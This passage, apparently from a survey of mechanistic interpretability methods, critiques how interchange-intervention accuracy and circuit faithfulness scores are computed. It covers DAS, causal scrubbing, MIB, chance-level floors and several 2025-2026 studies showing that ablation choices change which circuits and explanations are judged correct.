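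For the equality task, each of the two variables has 1,000 pairs in which the source changes the variable's value and 1,000 in which it doesn't. DAS scored 99.4% on the first kind, averaged over the two variables, and almost exactly 100% on the second. PLOT scored 99.2% on the first kind and between 99.0% and 99.9% on the second. Scoring the two kinds separately confirms that both methods succeed, because a site with no effect would score 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second.

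Chang and colleagues call a pair sensitive if the source changes the value of the variable, which doesn't always change the answer. It does on their tasks, where a different equality relation always reverses the answer, a different carry always changes a digit of the binary sum, and a different answer position means a different letter. But in the Boolean task (a and b) or c, the source changes x = (a and b) in 24 of the 64 pairs, and the answer changes in only 12 of those, because c is true in the other bases. A site that does nothing would score 50% on such a "sensitive" set. Researchers who use this protocol on a task with "and" or "or" should therefore also sort the pairs by whether the predicted answer changes.

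In their binary addition experiment, Chang and colleagues used all 256 possible inputs as bases and paired each with 26 sources. Eight of the sources differ from the base in one input bit, and the other 18 target particular carries. For each carry, the researchers split the test pairs into those that change it and those that don't, and gave the two groups equal weight regardless of size. Adding more uninformative pairs to the test set would therefore not raise the score.

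### Inputs that the network gets wrong

The networks in the 2023 DAS paper and the equality and addition networks in PLOT solve their tasks perfectly, so there are no wrongly answered inputs to drop. Language models do make mistakes, and studies differ in how they handle the inputs these models get wrong.

Mueller and colleagues remove every pair in which the model answers the base or any counterfactual incorrectly. Chang and colleagues do the same in their multiple-choice experiment with Gemma-2-2B. The filter makes the result easier to interpret, since a failed swap can no longer be due to an ordinary mistake, but it also changes which inputs are tested. Gemma gets 74% of MIB's additions right, so if its errors on base and source were independent, about 55% of the pairs would remain. For Llama-3.1 8B, which gets 95% right, about 90% would remain. A score for Gemma's carry variable therefore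 covers a smaller and probably easier part of the task.

Wu and colleagues kept the wrong answers. Alpaca's accuracy on the price task is 85%, yet the best IIA for the left boundary is 90%, which is possible because a swap can repair a base that the model would otherwise get wrong. They also scored the algorithm with two boundaries separately on inputs that the model gets right and on inputs that it gets wrong:

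| Inputs used | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 86% |
| Only those it gets right | 100% | 88% |
| Only those it gets wrong | 0% | 71% |

The 71% in the last row is weaker evidence than they suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism even when it fails, because they compare it with an accuracy of zero. On a yes/no task, a network that gives the wrong answer to every base will agree with the algorithm whenever the swap should reverse the correct answer. A site that does nothing would therefore score π, the share of pairs whose answer should change, on these inputs, assuming that the wrong answers are still "yes" or "no". If half of the pairs should change, that is 50%, and the margin is 21 points rather than 71. The result still supports their reading, as does the pattern of scores across layers and positions, which has a correlation of 0.84 with that of the main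 experiment.

Dropping inputs that the model answers incorrectly also limits the claim, because an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't explain the model's mistakes. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

### Which variables, and how the scores combine

For algorithms with two intermediate variables, the formula in the DAS paper takes one source per variable and swaps both. In the experiments, each example either swapped both variables, using two sources, or swapped one variable, using one source. The appendix says only that the choice was random, and the reported IIA is the share of successes over this mixture. Wu and colleagues used a single source in each test, so an algorithm that fails only when values from two different sources are combined would look perfect in their data. Mueller and colleagues test variables individually, as do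 Chang and colleagues. Experiments on small networks have also tried drawing a random subset of variables for every test.

None of the four studies requires every variable to pass. MIB scores each variable separately. Chang and colleagues usually report the average over variables, which can hide a weak one. On binary addition, the best version of PLOT without DAS averaged 93.6% across three carries, but it would get the same average with 100% on two carries and 81% on the third. To support the claim that the network implements the whole adder, a study would need to report the score for each carry and, ideally, the share of bases on which all three swaps succeed.

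Researchers also have to combine scores across layers. MIB reports both the mean over layers and the best layer's score for each method. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma, DAS averages 95% for the answer letter and swapping the full vector averages 62%, but both reach 100% at their best layers. The best-layer score shows whether the variable can be swapped anywhere in the model, and for the answer letter even swapping the full vector, a crude method, works at some layer. The mean is higher when a method succeeds at more layers, including layers that may not contain the variable.

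Wu and colleagues report the highest score over positions and layers, for the best of three random seeds. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a fair comparison would select the random baseline's score the same way.

In MIB's task about Mary and John, the algorithm predicts the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and MIB reports the mean squared error instead of accuracy. This task changes both Sim and ℙ in the general definition, so its result can't be placed on the same scale as the others.

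### Do the test pairs resemble the training pairs?

A learned alignment can fit its training pairs without capturing the variable. Geiger and colleagues created held-out test pairs for DAS, but the results in their main tables are for training data. Training and test scores may differ only slightly on the equality task, because the network is small and they used 640,000 training examples. This is less certain for BERT, where they fitted a rotation of a 768-dimensional vector to between 10,000 and 24,000 examples.

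Wu and colleagues used 20,000 training examples, 200 examples to choose the best rotation during training, and 1,000 held-out examples for the test, all from the same distribution. They then changed the distribution in three ways:

- After fitting the left-boundary algorithm to the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49, they tested it on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the first and 95% on the second.
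- With random sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" in front of the prompt, the algorithm with two boundaries got 83%.
- With "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", it also got 83%, although the scores fell in the last layers at the final token.

These tests were useful on a model with random weights, where Boundless DAS found alignments that scored up to 69% even though the model's accuracy on the task was close to zero. A dummy classifier that always gives the most frequent label would score 66%, and some of the alignments behaved similarly, pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the input. On the changed prompts, the random model's IIA fell to 0%. An ordinary test set from the same distribution might not have exposed the problem.

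Chang and colleagues deliberately use different mixtures of input pairs at different stages. In the equality task, about half of the pairs used to find candidate sites change at least one variable, while the pairs used to choose the final site and strength all change exactly one. In the multiple-choice task, the pairs used to choose the site and strength all change the variable in question, so that stage does not penalise a swap for changing answers it should leave alone. For binary addition, they split the data by base input, so the same input can be a source in both training and testing.

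The same model can get noticeably different scores under two such protocols. For Gemma on multiple choice, Mueller and colleagues report best-layer DAS scores of 96% for the position of the answer and 100% for its letter. Chang and colleagues get 92% and 87%, so the two sets of results might suggest opposite conclusions about which variable DAS finds more easily. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule, because Chang and colleagues choose the layer on separate data, generate a much larger dataset, and look only at the last token, whereas MIB's baselines can also use the token of the correct letter.

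### Causal scrubbing's answer

In the studies above, researchers choose the pairs by hand, with some purpose in mind. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves much less to choose, because the hypothesis and the dataset together determine the replacement inputs. A hypothesis here names the parts of the network that matter and says what each of them computes. The procedure is:

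1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each part that feeds the output and that the hypothesis names, draw another input at random from those that give the part's variable the same value as the reference input does.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, draw an input with no restriction.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed the named parts, using the newly drawn input as the reference.
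5. Compute the output from all these pieces and compare it with the right answer for the original reference input.

Suppose the hypothesis for the Boolean task is that one part of the network computes x = a and b, another carries c, and the rest doesn't affect the output. If the reference input has a and b true and c false, the first part gets its activations from one of the two inputs with a and b both true, and the second part from one of the four inputs with c false. The rest of the network can get its activations from any of the eight inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output true.

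This rule preserves the distribution of inputs that each part sees. Let P be the probability of an input under the dataset and X the variable assigned to a part. The reference input has X = v with probability P(X = v), and the replacement s then comes from the inputs with that value. Overall,

$$\sum_v P(X=v)\,P(s\mid X=v)=P(s)$$

so each replacement input, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary input. The argument applies again at every level of step 4.

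Causal scrubbing weights values by how often they occur in the dataset. In the Boolean task, x is true for a quarter of inputs, so the part that computes x receives a true value a quarter of the time. Among the 12 pairs where a swap should change the answer, the source has x true half the time. A researcher who balances the pairs gives rare values more weight than they have in the data. Causal scrubbing therefore measures whether the hypothesis explains the network's behaviour on the dataset as it is. If the network handles a rare value in an unexpected way, causal scrubbing penalises the hypothesis only in proportion to how often that value occurs.

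It also never runs the kind of swap at the centre of DAS. Every replacement is one that the hypothesis says should make no difference, so the expected answer is always the one for the reference input. What makes the test demanding is that it replaces everything at once. A hypothesis that leaves out an important part will usually damage the output, because that part gets a random input. (The errors may cancel in the average, and the pieces can combine into activations that no single input produces.)

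A useless site can still score well above zero under causal scrubbing. For y = a AND b, a hypothesis might assign a to a part that has no effect on the output and leave out the part that really carries a. Causal scrubbing then gives the real carrier a random value of a and keeps b unchanged. The output still matches in 75% of cases, the same rate as for a swap that does nothing in the ordinary test, so causal scrubbing results need a baseline too.

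### Who reports the floor

Wu and colleagues come closest to reporting the score a useless site would get, since they include both the random rotation and the most frequent label as baselines. Geiger and colleagues' tests on random networks serve a similar purpose. Their brute-force search over groups of neurons is a less helpful comparison, partly because the same nine numbers appear for the equality network and for BERT, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

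In MIB's main results on variables, the crudest baseline is the full-vector swap. That corresponds to the fourth row of the first table in this section, and the second row has no counterpart. The part of MIB that scores circuits handles this better. Its faithfulness measure is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is a difference between the model's scores for two answers, N is the whole network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. An empty circuit scores 0 by construction, and Mueller and colleagues also report results for random circuits.

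We can often calculate the floor for accuracy scores from the protocol. Where a paper reports no measured floor, the table lists the calculated one beside the best DAS score.

| Test | Score of a swap with no effect | Best DAS score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, both relations (Geiger and colleagues) | about 50% | 100% |
| Price above the lower bound, Alpaca (Wu and colleagues) | about 50%, measured with a random rotation | 90% |
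| Whole price bracket, Alpaca (Wu and colleagues) | about 60%, measured with a random rotation | 72% |
| Position of the answer, Gemma (Mueller and colleagues) | about 33% | 96% |
| Carry in addition, Llama (Mueller and colleagues) | about 25% | 66% |
| Continent of a city, Gemma (Mueller and colleagues) | at least 50% | 84% |

Raw IIA is higher for the whole price bracket (72%), whose algorithm Wu and colleagues reject, than for the carry (66%), whose algorithm Mueller and colleagues think shows faint signs of success. One way to correct for the floor s₀ is to compute (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), the gain over the floor as a share of the largest possible gain. The corrected scores are 30% for the bracket, 55% for the carry, and 80% for the lower bound, which Wu and colleagues accept.

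But the correction depends on choosing the right useless site. If copying the source's answer scores about 50% on MIB's addition pairs, the carry result falls to 32%, about the same as the rejected bracket algorithm.

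## Small-network experiments that vary the intervention distribution

When two published studies report different scores, they usually differ in network, task and method as well as in how they sampled the swaps, so we can't tell how much the sampling contributed. Asiaee held the network and the hypotheses fixed and changed only the number of internal values in each swap.

### Light and heavy swaps on the same network

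The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs, and it classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. The high-level models here are not algorithms that a person could read. They are smaller versions of the same network with only some of the units left in the second hidden layer. Asiaee made them in four ways:

- Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images.
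- Random pruning removes units at random.
- Soft interventions merge units, with learned linear formulas standing in for the ones that disappear.
- Hard pruning sets units to zero and deletes their outgoing weights.

The main experiments keep 64, 128 or 256 units. Each test draws two images, a base and a source. Each kept unit takes its value from the source image with probability p and from the base image otherwise, with the same swaps in the full and the reduced network. The score is the share of tests in which both networks choose the same digit. The table lists the seven models for which Asiaee reports scores at both values of p.

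| How the smaller model was made | Units kept | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Soft interventions | 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Random pruning | 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 |
| Variance-based pruning | 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 |
| Soft interventions | 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 |
| Soft interventions | 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 |
| Variance-based pruning | 64 | 0.364 | 0.633 |

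A researcher who requires a score of 0.90 would reject all seven models at p = 0.5 and accept six of them at p = 0.1.

The order of the models changes much less. Among models of the same size, only the two with 128 units switch order, with variance-based pruning ahead by 0.010 at p = 0.5 and soft interventions ahead by 0.039 at p = 0.1. Across all sizes, 3 of the 21 pairs switch. In all three, the scores at p = 0.5 differ by less than 0.046, the stated half-width of each score's confidence interval, so the switches may be noise.

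Changing p affects the size of the lead more than which method leads. With 64 units, soft interventions beat variance-based pruning by 0.296 at p = 0.1 but by only 0.098 at p = 0.5. With 256 units, variance-based pruning leads by 0.006 at p = 0.1, which looks like a tie, and by 0.130 at p = 0.5.

The table omits hard pruning because it scores about 0.10 at every size, which is chance level for ten digits. Even when it keeps 384 of the 512 units at p = 0.1, it scores no higher, while random pruning scores 0.988. A fault in how those models were built seems a more likely cause than hard pruning itself.

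### Why heavier swaps cost so much

With 256 units kept, p = 0.1 replaces about 26 of them and almost never more than 45, while p = 0.5 replaces about 128 and almost never fewer than 100. The two distributions therefore barely overlap (their total variation distance is close to 1), so a score of 0.990 at p = 0.1 is very weak evidence about swaps that replace many units.

The fall in the pruned models may also have a fairly simple cause. At p = 0.5, the 128 replaced units make up half of the reduced layer but only a quarter of the full one, where the 256 units that pruning removed still hold values from the base image. The source image therefore affects the reduced network more than the full one. At p = 0.1 the shares are 10% and 5%, and replacing either is unlikely to change the predicted digit very often. This would also explain why variance-based pruning does best at 256 units, since the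 units it removes change little from one image to the next. Asiaee doesn't separate this effect from others, so the explanation remains a guess.

If the guess is right, the scores at p = 0.5 are low because the full network relies on units that the smaller model leaves out. Ordinary test images don't show this because the omitted and retained units agree about the digit. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the smaller model captures the computation. But heavy swaps feed both networks a mixture of two images that no single image would produce, and someone who only wants a compressed classifier may not mind if the networks disagree on such mixtures. Asiaee recommends reporting scores for both weak and strong interventions, which seems sensible because neither score can be inferred from the other.

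These swap experiments come from a single-author preprint and cover one small network on an easy task, with only two values of p for most models. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to other networks, but not its size.

### Changing how similarity is measured

Asiaee also scored one fixed model at p = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 with three measures. The first checks only whether the two networks choose the same digit. The second and third compare the networks' outputs in more detail, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the Euclidean distance, respectively. Both are capped at 1 so that the scores stay between 0 and 1.

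Up to p = 0.2, all the scores lie between 0.94 and 0.99 and their confidence intervals overlap. At p = 0.5, the score is 0.674 when only the chosen digit counts and 0.578 with the KL divergence, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. A likely reason is that two networks can choose the same digit with very different confidence, which lowers only the KL-based score.

A cutoff of 0.90 rejects this model at p = 0.5 under both measures, so the choice of measure affects only how far below the cutoff it scores. The agreement at lower p is also less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals are 0.067 wide. That is wider than the range from 0.94 to 0.99, so measures on opposite sides of a 0.95 cutoff could still count as agreeing.

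The drop happens somewhere between p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, where there are no measurements, so we don't know how much swapping it takes to change the verdict for this model.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

In these experiments, the intervention distribution matters because every smaller model fails on some swaps. A different problem arises when several rival explanations pass every test. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score reliably from identifying the right explanation, and claims to help only with estimation.

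Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals by exhaustive search. They trained tiny networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five units each, to compute logic functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. They then searched in two ways:

- In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down an algorithm, tried every way of assigning its variables to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%.
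- In the circuit-first search, they deleted parts of the network, kept every remaining circuit that still gave the right answers by itself, and then labelled its neurons with logic gates.

In one XOR network with three units per hidden layer, the algorithm-first search tested two algorithms and found perfect assignments for both, 159 in total. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

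As layer size increased from two to five units, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search and from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions.

Reweighting the swaps can't separate the rival explanations found by the algorithm-first search. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time over all pairs of base and source, which is 16 pairs for two Boolean inputs. An explanation that scores perfectly on all of them also scores perfectly under any weighting.

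New kinds of swap might catch wrong hypotheses that the current score misses. The definition never takes two variables from two different sources in the same test, so a hypothesis that fails only on such joint swaps can still get a perfect score. The paper says a perfect score on every variable shows that all possible interventions agree, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

Some of the rivals are not really different, though. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect assignments for four of them. One is

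(a or b) and not (a and b),

and another is

not ((a and b) or not (a or b)).

The second formula uses the opposite of each variable in the first, stored in the same neurons. A swap that transfers "a or b" also transfers "not (a or b)", so no interchange intervention could distinguish the two formulas. The other two formulas form a pair of the same kind, so the four amount to two hypotheses. The formulas in this second pair compute XOR and then redundantly combine it with "a or b" again.

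Those two hypotheses make different predictions. Both assign "a or b" to the third neuron of the first hidden layer. Suppose both inputs are false in the base, only b is true in the source, and that neuron is swapped. The short formula predicts true, because "a or b" is now true and "a and b" is still false. The longer formula predicts false, because it takes XOR from other neurons, which still hold the base's values. The network can give only one of these answers, and this pair is among the 16, so at most one of the two assignments can score 100% under the published definition. Either the search applied a weaker test than the definition or the table of results contains an error, so the counts of rival algorithms deserve some caution.

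The circuit-first search leaves more room for new interventions because it uses no interchange interventions. Much of its ambiguity comes from the choice of threshold between "true" and "false" in a neuron's activations. For example, one neuron counts as "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and as "neither" with a threshold of 0.321, so its activation must be lowest when both inputs are true, highest when both are false, and in between otherwise.

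A swap could test these labels. If we copy the neuron's value from an input with only b true into a run with both inputs false, the variable should stay the same under the label "not both" and change from true to false under "neither". Méloux and colleagues didn't run such swaps on the circuits. In the network with the four formulas, the algorithm-first search, which does use swaps, left 12 assignments, while the circuit-first search left 114,230 labelled circuits. The two searches cover different sets of explanations, so these counts only suggest that swaps help rule out explanations.

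The experiments did vary one distribution, the mix of inputs used in training. Across 100 networks trained on skewed mixtures, the number of algorithms with perfect assignments didn't depend significantly on the skew, but more skewed mixtures led to more circuits. Changing the training mix changes the network itself, so these results don't show how a different choice of test swaps would have affected the explanations of a given network.

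### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

The search above assigned variables to whole neurons. DAS allows more freedom by rotating the activations first, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation is replaced by an arbitrary invertible function. They prove that some such function gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, under five conditions:

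- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every possible answer can be produced by some activation in each layer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the function roughly as follows.

1. Choose a function that turns each activation vector into new coordinates, such that every single coordinate identifies the input. This is possible because countably many inputs fit easily on the real line. The coordinate assigned to a variable x then determines the value of x, but it determines everything else about the input too.
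2. Swap that coordinate between a base and a source. The result is a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the function is still free to send it to any activation.
3. From the coordinates, work out the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap, and send the combination to an activation that makes the network give this answer.

The function carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer. The theorem covers every interchange intervention, including joint swaps, so such a function scores 100% on each one. Its score therefore stays at 100% under any distribution over these swaps and in any worst-case test over them.

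The theorem proves only that a perfect function exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to see whether they could learn one in practice. They first used the equality task from the original DAS experiments, with a small network of 16 units per hidden layer. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for the two algorithms that compare pairs of inputs, as in the original study. With the non-linear functions, IIA stayed close to 100% in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores these variables. A large enough function also reached over 80% IIA on the first layer of an untrained network.

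One algorithm, which stores the first of the four input vectors in a variable and then computes the answer in one step, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. A useless site scores about the same on this task. But the vector seems to be recoverable from the activations, and Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small. If so, the low score reflects the limits of the search and isn't evidence against the algorithm.

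The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to predict the name that comes next in a text about two people, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear functions reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

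The researchers measured these scores on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set did not expose the problem. But IIA was low when none of the names in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences. Changing the prompts likewise exposed the problem in the Alpaca model with random weights.

So a new input distribution can reveal that an alignment has memorised its training data, provided the researcher fits the alignment before testing it on the new inputs. It is much less useful for choosing between algorithms. Failure on new names shows that this particular function doesn't generalise, but a function fitted for the correct algorithm could fail in the same way. Adding the new names to the training data would probably restore the high score, since the theorem covers them too.

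Muratore and Mathis restrict the alignment to linear maps to avoid the theorem. The Pythia results partly support this restriction. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, and linear maps' scores rise roughly with its accuracy, whereas the largest non-linear function scores close to 100% throughout training. But Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task.

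## Language-model circuits scored again under other interventions

A circuit claim needs no learned map between activations and variables, so a flexible map cannot inflate its score. But the score depends on what the researcher puts in place of the rest of the network. Several studies have changed only the test, keeping fixed a published circuit or a set of candidate circuits. Their models are small by 2026 standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

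Besides resample ablation, which is an interchange intervention, researchers mostly use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, and zero ablation, which replaces it with zeros. Neither is an interchange intervention, because the replacement value doesn't come from any one source input, and usually no single input would make the network produce it. Mean and resample ablation remove what varies between the chosen inputs and keep what they share, such as the grammar of a common sentence pattern, while zero ablation removes both.

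Resampling also adds information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that names the sport a famous athlete plays. When all the model's activations are replaced by their means, it picks the right sport out of three about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they are resampled, it scores 0%, because the replacement prompt always concerns an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but far more under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues don't think the 0% refutes the researchers who proposed the circuit, because those researchers only wanted to find where in the model the recall happens.

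### One circuit, many scores

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, and its task is the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that the prompt mentions only once. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that seemed to do this job. Their score was the share of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovers:

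$$\frac{\mathbb E\,[F_{\text{right}}-F_{\text{wrong}}]}{\mathbb E\,[M_{\text{right}}-M_{\text{wrong}}]}\times 100$$

Here M is the intact model's score for a name, and F is the score after the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. At 100%, the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one by the same margin as the whole model does. Above 100% the margin is larger, and below 0% the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

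Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with means over prompts that contain three different names. They left each circuit head unchanged only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. The circuit scored 87%. Miller and colleagues compared the tests in seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices, so they varied the choices on this circuit.

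| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower (significant for heads, not for connections) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the other order |
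| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis names particular connections at particular positions, so the test that fits it best replaces individual connections at specific positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit omits something that lowers the full model's preference for the correct name.

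Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. They add that Wang and colleagues might have chosen different connections with another test. That is plausible, but the experiment kept the circuit fixed, so it shows only that the score changed.

A newer test of the same circuit gives a steadier result. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced all connections outside the circuit with resampled values and checked only whether it gave the same answer as the intact model. It did so 99% of the time on prompts with one order of the names. Copies of the circuit with three quarters of the connections swapped for others agreed only 48% of the time, so the baseline for this test is about half. The conclusion that the circuit's connections suffice to pick the right name still holds, although we can't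 tell from the recovered percentage how strongly they favor it.

The verdict on another circuit, from a four-layer model that completes argument names in Python documentation, held up less well. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak tested the circuit in 2023 by resampling whole heads. Miller and colleagues found that if the two had replaced single connections instead, they would have been less confident in the circuit using resampled values and more confident using means. Geng and colleagues later resampled connections and measured only 34% agreement between the circuit and the model.

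### Percentages with small denominators

The last row of the table looks like a change in the aggregation rule, but it is equally a change in the intervention distribution. Write M_i for the intact model's preference on prompt i and F_i for the circuit's. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i M_i}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{F_i}{M_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}$$

Wang and colleagues' score is an average of the per-prompt percentages, weighted by how strongly the model prefers the right name. Averaging the percentages directly gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 3.2 and 0.6. The percentages are then 80% and 600%, so the weighted average is 93% and the plain average is 340%.

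Real prompts behave like this. Miller and colleagues found single prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the prompts spread over a range of up to 50 points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well. (Other researchers have since searched for the inputs on which this circuit fails worst.)

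The extreme percentages are probably poor evidence about the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: the one with two names, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. They found a separate circuit for each prompt and still got extreme scores, so the cause can't be a mismatch between one prompt and a circuit averaged over many. For one subject-verb prompt, the error relative to the model's behaviour was 0.27 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit, although adding connections should reduce the error.

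Relative errors were very large mostly on prompts where the denominator was small, because the model's own preference hardly changed between the clean and the altered prompt. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also explain why circuits of a fixed size do relatively worse there. When the model's response is weak, its most important connections contribute much less, but the many minor ones outside the circuit contribute nearly as much as they do otherwise, so the circuit misses a larger share of the total. They call most of the variation between prompts benign and prefer the weighted score.

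Their explanation accounts for the extreme outliers, but it explains the 50-point spread in the middle half less well. The weighted score also lets overshoots and undershoots cancel. If a circuit recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, and the model's preference is equal on all of them, the weighted score is a perfect 100%. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the model's preferences would avoid both problems. It gives an error of 50% in this case and 32% in the example with two prompts.

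### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A researcher who only compares circuits with each other may not care if a new test moves all their scores together. Geng and colleagues asked whether the order stays right. They used four tasks with published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 small, and ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark in which the researchers who built the models know which components do the work. For each task they made up to 180 rivals by exchanging some of the known circuit's connections (or heads, in one task) for others, so that every rival had the same size. Then they compared the rivals in pairs:

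1. On 100 prompts, they measured how close each circuit's output distribution was to the intact model's, using the KL divergence. This is the faithfulness score, and they computed it with resampled, mean and zero replacements.
2. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, always with resampled values from three other prompts. (In the task with years, they counted valid answers instead.)
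3. They counted a pair as misranked if the first measure preferred the circuit that did worse on the second.

They repeated the comparison for circuits from four automated search methods, with 30 runs per method and task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs.

| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copies, two-name task | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited copies, later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
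| Edited copies, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited copies, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Search results, the four tasks above | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Search results, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

The choice of replacement changes the ranking. In the task with years, zero ablation orders the pairs at about chance level. No replacement is worst in every task, since mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation in the two-name task.

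Part of the difference between the columns comes from the design, though. The yardstick in step 2 uses resampling, so only the first column compares two tests with the same replacement. If the yardstick had used means, the column for means would probably look better. Running a circuit alone requires choosing some replacement, so a neutral yardstick is hard to find.

The misrankings under resampling are also mostly small. With 100 prompts and three replacement prompts for each, the yardstick uses 300 answers, so each answer counts for a third of a percentage point. Among the edited copies on the four published tasks, the median misranked pair under resampling differed by one point, or three answers. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by five points or more (about 0.7% of all 50,535 pairs). Under zero ablation, the median misranked pair differed by 14 points, and 21% of all pairs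 were misranked and differed by at least five points. Sampling error can easily produce a one-point difference, but not many of the large ones.

The known circuit usually kept its rank under resampling. In comparisons between it and its edited copies, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of pairs on any task, with an average loss below 1.5 points. Comparisons between published circuits and the results of automated search were less reliable. For EAP-IG, a widely used gradient-based search method, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 42% of comparisons on the four published tasks, again with an average loss of about 1.5 points. Replacing the KL divergence with either of two other similarity measures barely changed the rate of misranking among search results on these tasks, which stayed at 16% to 18%.

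Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements themselves. The retained components receive unusual inputs and compute something they would not compute in the intact model, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored the normal values of some excluded connections, identically for both circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair, then checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. The ranking became correct in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically the inputs to one component, was enough.

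This makes it likely that the replacements contributed to the wrong rankings. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the same search, with its 50 attempts, could overturn a correct ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the restored values may carry information the circuit would not have computed itself, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. The experiments therefore changed how the circuits rank by behaviour, which is a weaker result than a change in the algorithm that researchers would attribute to the model.

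### When the replacement decides what belongs in the circuit

The choice of intervention changes which circuit is judged correct, even in an example where the right answer should be beyond dispute. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program outputs, at each position of a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an attention head needs the positions of the characters, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

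Miller and colleagues point out that the positional information this connection carries is the same for every prompt. Resampling the connection from another prompt changes nothing, so it doesn't count as part of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero removes the positional information, which makes the connection essential. An earlier benchmark had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search methods that rely on resampling, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, and adapted two of the methods to work on single connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

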